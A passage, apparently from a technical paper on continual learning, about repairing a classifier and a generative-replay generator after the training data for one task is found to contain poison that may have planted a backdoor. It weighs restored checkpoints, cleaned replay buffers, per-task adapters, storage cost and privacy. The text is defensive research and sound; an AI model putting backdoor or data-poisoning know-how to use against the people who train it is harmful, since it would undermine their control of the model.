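Suppose an owner has trained a classifier on five tasks and then discovers that the data for task 3 contained poison. With a buffer, the owner can delete or relabel the poisoned records. The classifier needs repair too, because its weights may still contain the backdoor. The owner can restore a copy saved before task 3 and train it on the cleaned buffer, which still has some real data from every task. Accuracy will probably suffer if the buffer is small.

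A generator is harder to repair. A copy saved before task 3 can only produce samples from tasks 1 and 2, and the system has already discarded the real data from later tasks. The owner could filter the current generator's output and train a new generator on what remains, but Kang and colleagues' results suggest this may not work well. If each task has its own adapter, the owner can discard the one for task 3 and keep the rest, although later adapters may have learned from its images.

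Keeping a copy of the generator from before each task makes recovery easier and lets the owner undo a suspicious task immediately, as Pawlak and colleagues do with their classifier. But each copy of the generator in the earlier example takes up another 40 MB, and old copies may reveal more about past data.

In standard generative replay, the owner also has to repair the classifier before using it to label more generated samples. A classifier restored from before the attack can label samples from tasks 1 and 2, but it has never learned the classes in tasks 4 and 5.
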